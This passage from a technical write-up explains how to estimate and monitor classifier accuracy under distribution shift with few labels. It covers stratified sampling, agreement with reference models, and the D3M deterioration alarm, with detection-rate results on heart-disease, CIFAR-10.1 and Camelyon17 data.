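Confidence doesn't help much in the two-subgroup example. With 100 labels, the correction removes AC's 32-point error, but the standard error is 4.8 points, compared with 5.0 from the labels alone. Agreement with a good reference model reduces the standard error more, because it can differ from correctness only where the reference is wrong. If the reference is wrong on 10% of the target, the standard error with 100 labels is at most √(0.1/100), or 3.2 points, and 40 labels are enough to keep it within 5 points. A poor reference can make the estimate noisier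 than one from the labels alone, unless the formula gives the agreement score less weight.

Stratified sampling divides the target into groups that can be identified without labels, labels a sample from each, and weights the results by the groups' known shares. Suppose A and B each make up half the target and a detector can separate them perfectly. Overall accuracy is 72.5%, and 100 random labels give a standard error of 4.5 points. Taking 30 labels from A and 70 from B, where the classifier's results vary more, lowers the standard error to 3.6 points. About 65 labels split this way would be as precise as 100 random ones. The groups don't have to match the real subgroups, since a bad division wastes labels but doesn't bias the estimate.

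Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Should We Intervene at Test Time?*, use a similar idea to choose between several prediction rules for a batch of images. They group images by the classes the rules predict, and weight each group by its share of the images they will apply the chosen rule to. They stop asking for labels when the remaining budget can't change the choice. Their analysis shows that if the labelled images favour the wrong rule, more labels only make the wrong choice more certain.

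The same risk applies to accuracy estimates. Someone who labels only the least confident predictions will miss the confident mistakes that a spurious correlation causes. They can still label uncertain images more often, as long as every image has some chance of being selected and the calculation corrects for the unequal chances.

### Alarms for deterioration

Disagreement-Driven Deterioration Monitoring (D3M) tests only whether a classifier has got worse. Nguyen, Shui and colleagues designed it for cases where labels arrive late (*Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels*). The network's last layer produces a range of plausible scores for each input instead of a single set of scores. D3M draws many alternative sets of predictions from these scores and records the highest rate at which any set disagrees with the main predictions.

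It first does this on many batches of held-out source data to find the normal range, then raises an alarm if a target batch exceeds, say, the 95th percentile of that range. On unchanged data, false alarms should then occur at most 5% of the time. The theory for detecting real deterioration assumes a covariate shift.

The table shows how often D3M detected deterioration in the tests.

| Data | 10 inputs | 20 inputs | 50 inputs |
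|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease records | 38% | 25% | 69% |
| CIFAR-10.1 (newly collected photographs) | 40% | 45% | 74% |
| Camelyon17 (tissue images) | 89% | 93% | 99% |

These averages include only runs in which D3M kept its false alarms within the limit. Even with 50 inputs, it missed about a quarter of the cases on CIFAR-10.1 and almost a third on the heart data.

Nguyen and colleagues also tested D3M on hospital records, with a model that predicts death within 14 days. The patient data changed over several years, but the model's performance barely changed. Measures of distance between the old and new data raised many alarms, but D3M did not. In another test, which involved a novel-subgroup shift, they trained the model only on patients aged 18 to 52 and added patients over 85 afterwards. D3M detected the deterioration more often as the older patients' share grew.

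D3M could miss a mix shift that involves a shortcut. For example, if the alternative predictions for the background-only Waterbirds classifier follow its probabilities, they disagree with the main predictions on about 5% of the source images but on only 1.6% of waterbirds on land. If the target contained only waterbirds on land, accuracy would fall from 95% to zero, but disagreement would fall too, so D3M would raise no alarm. Labeling ten random target images would reveal the problem, because the classifier would get all ten wrong.
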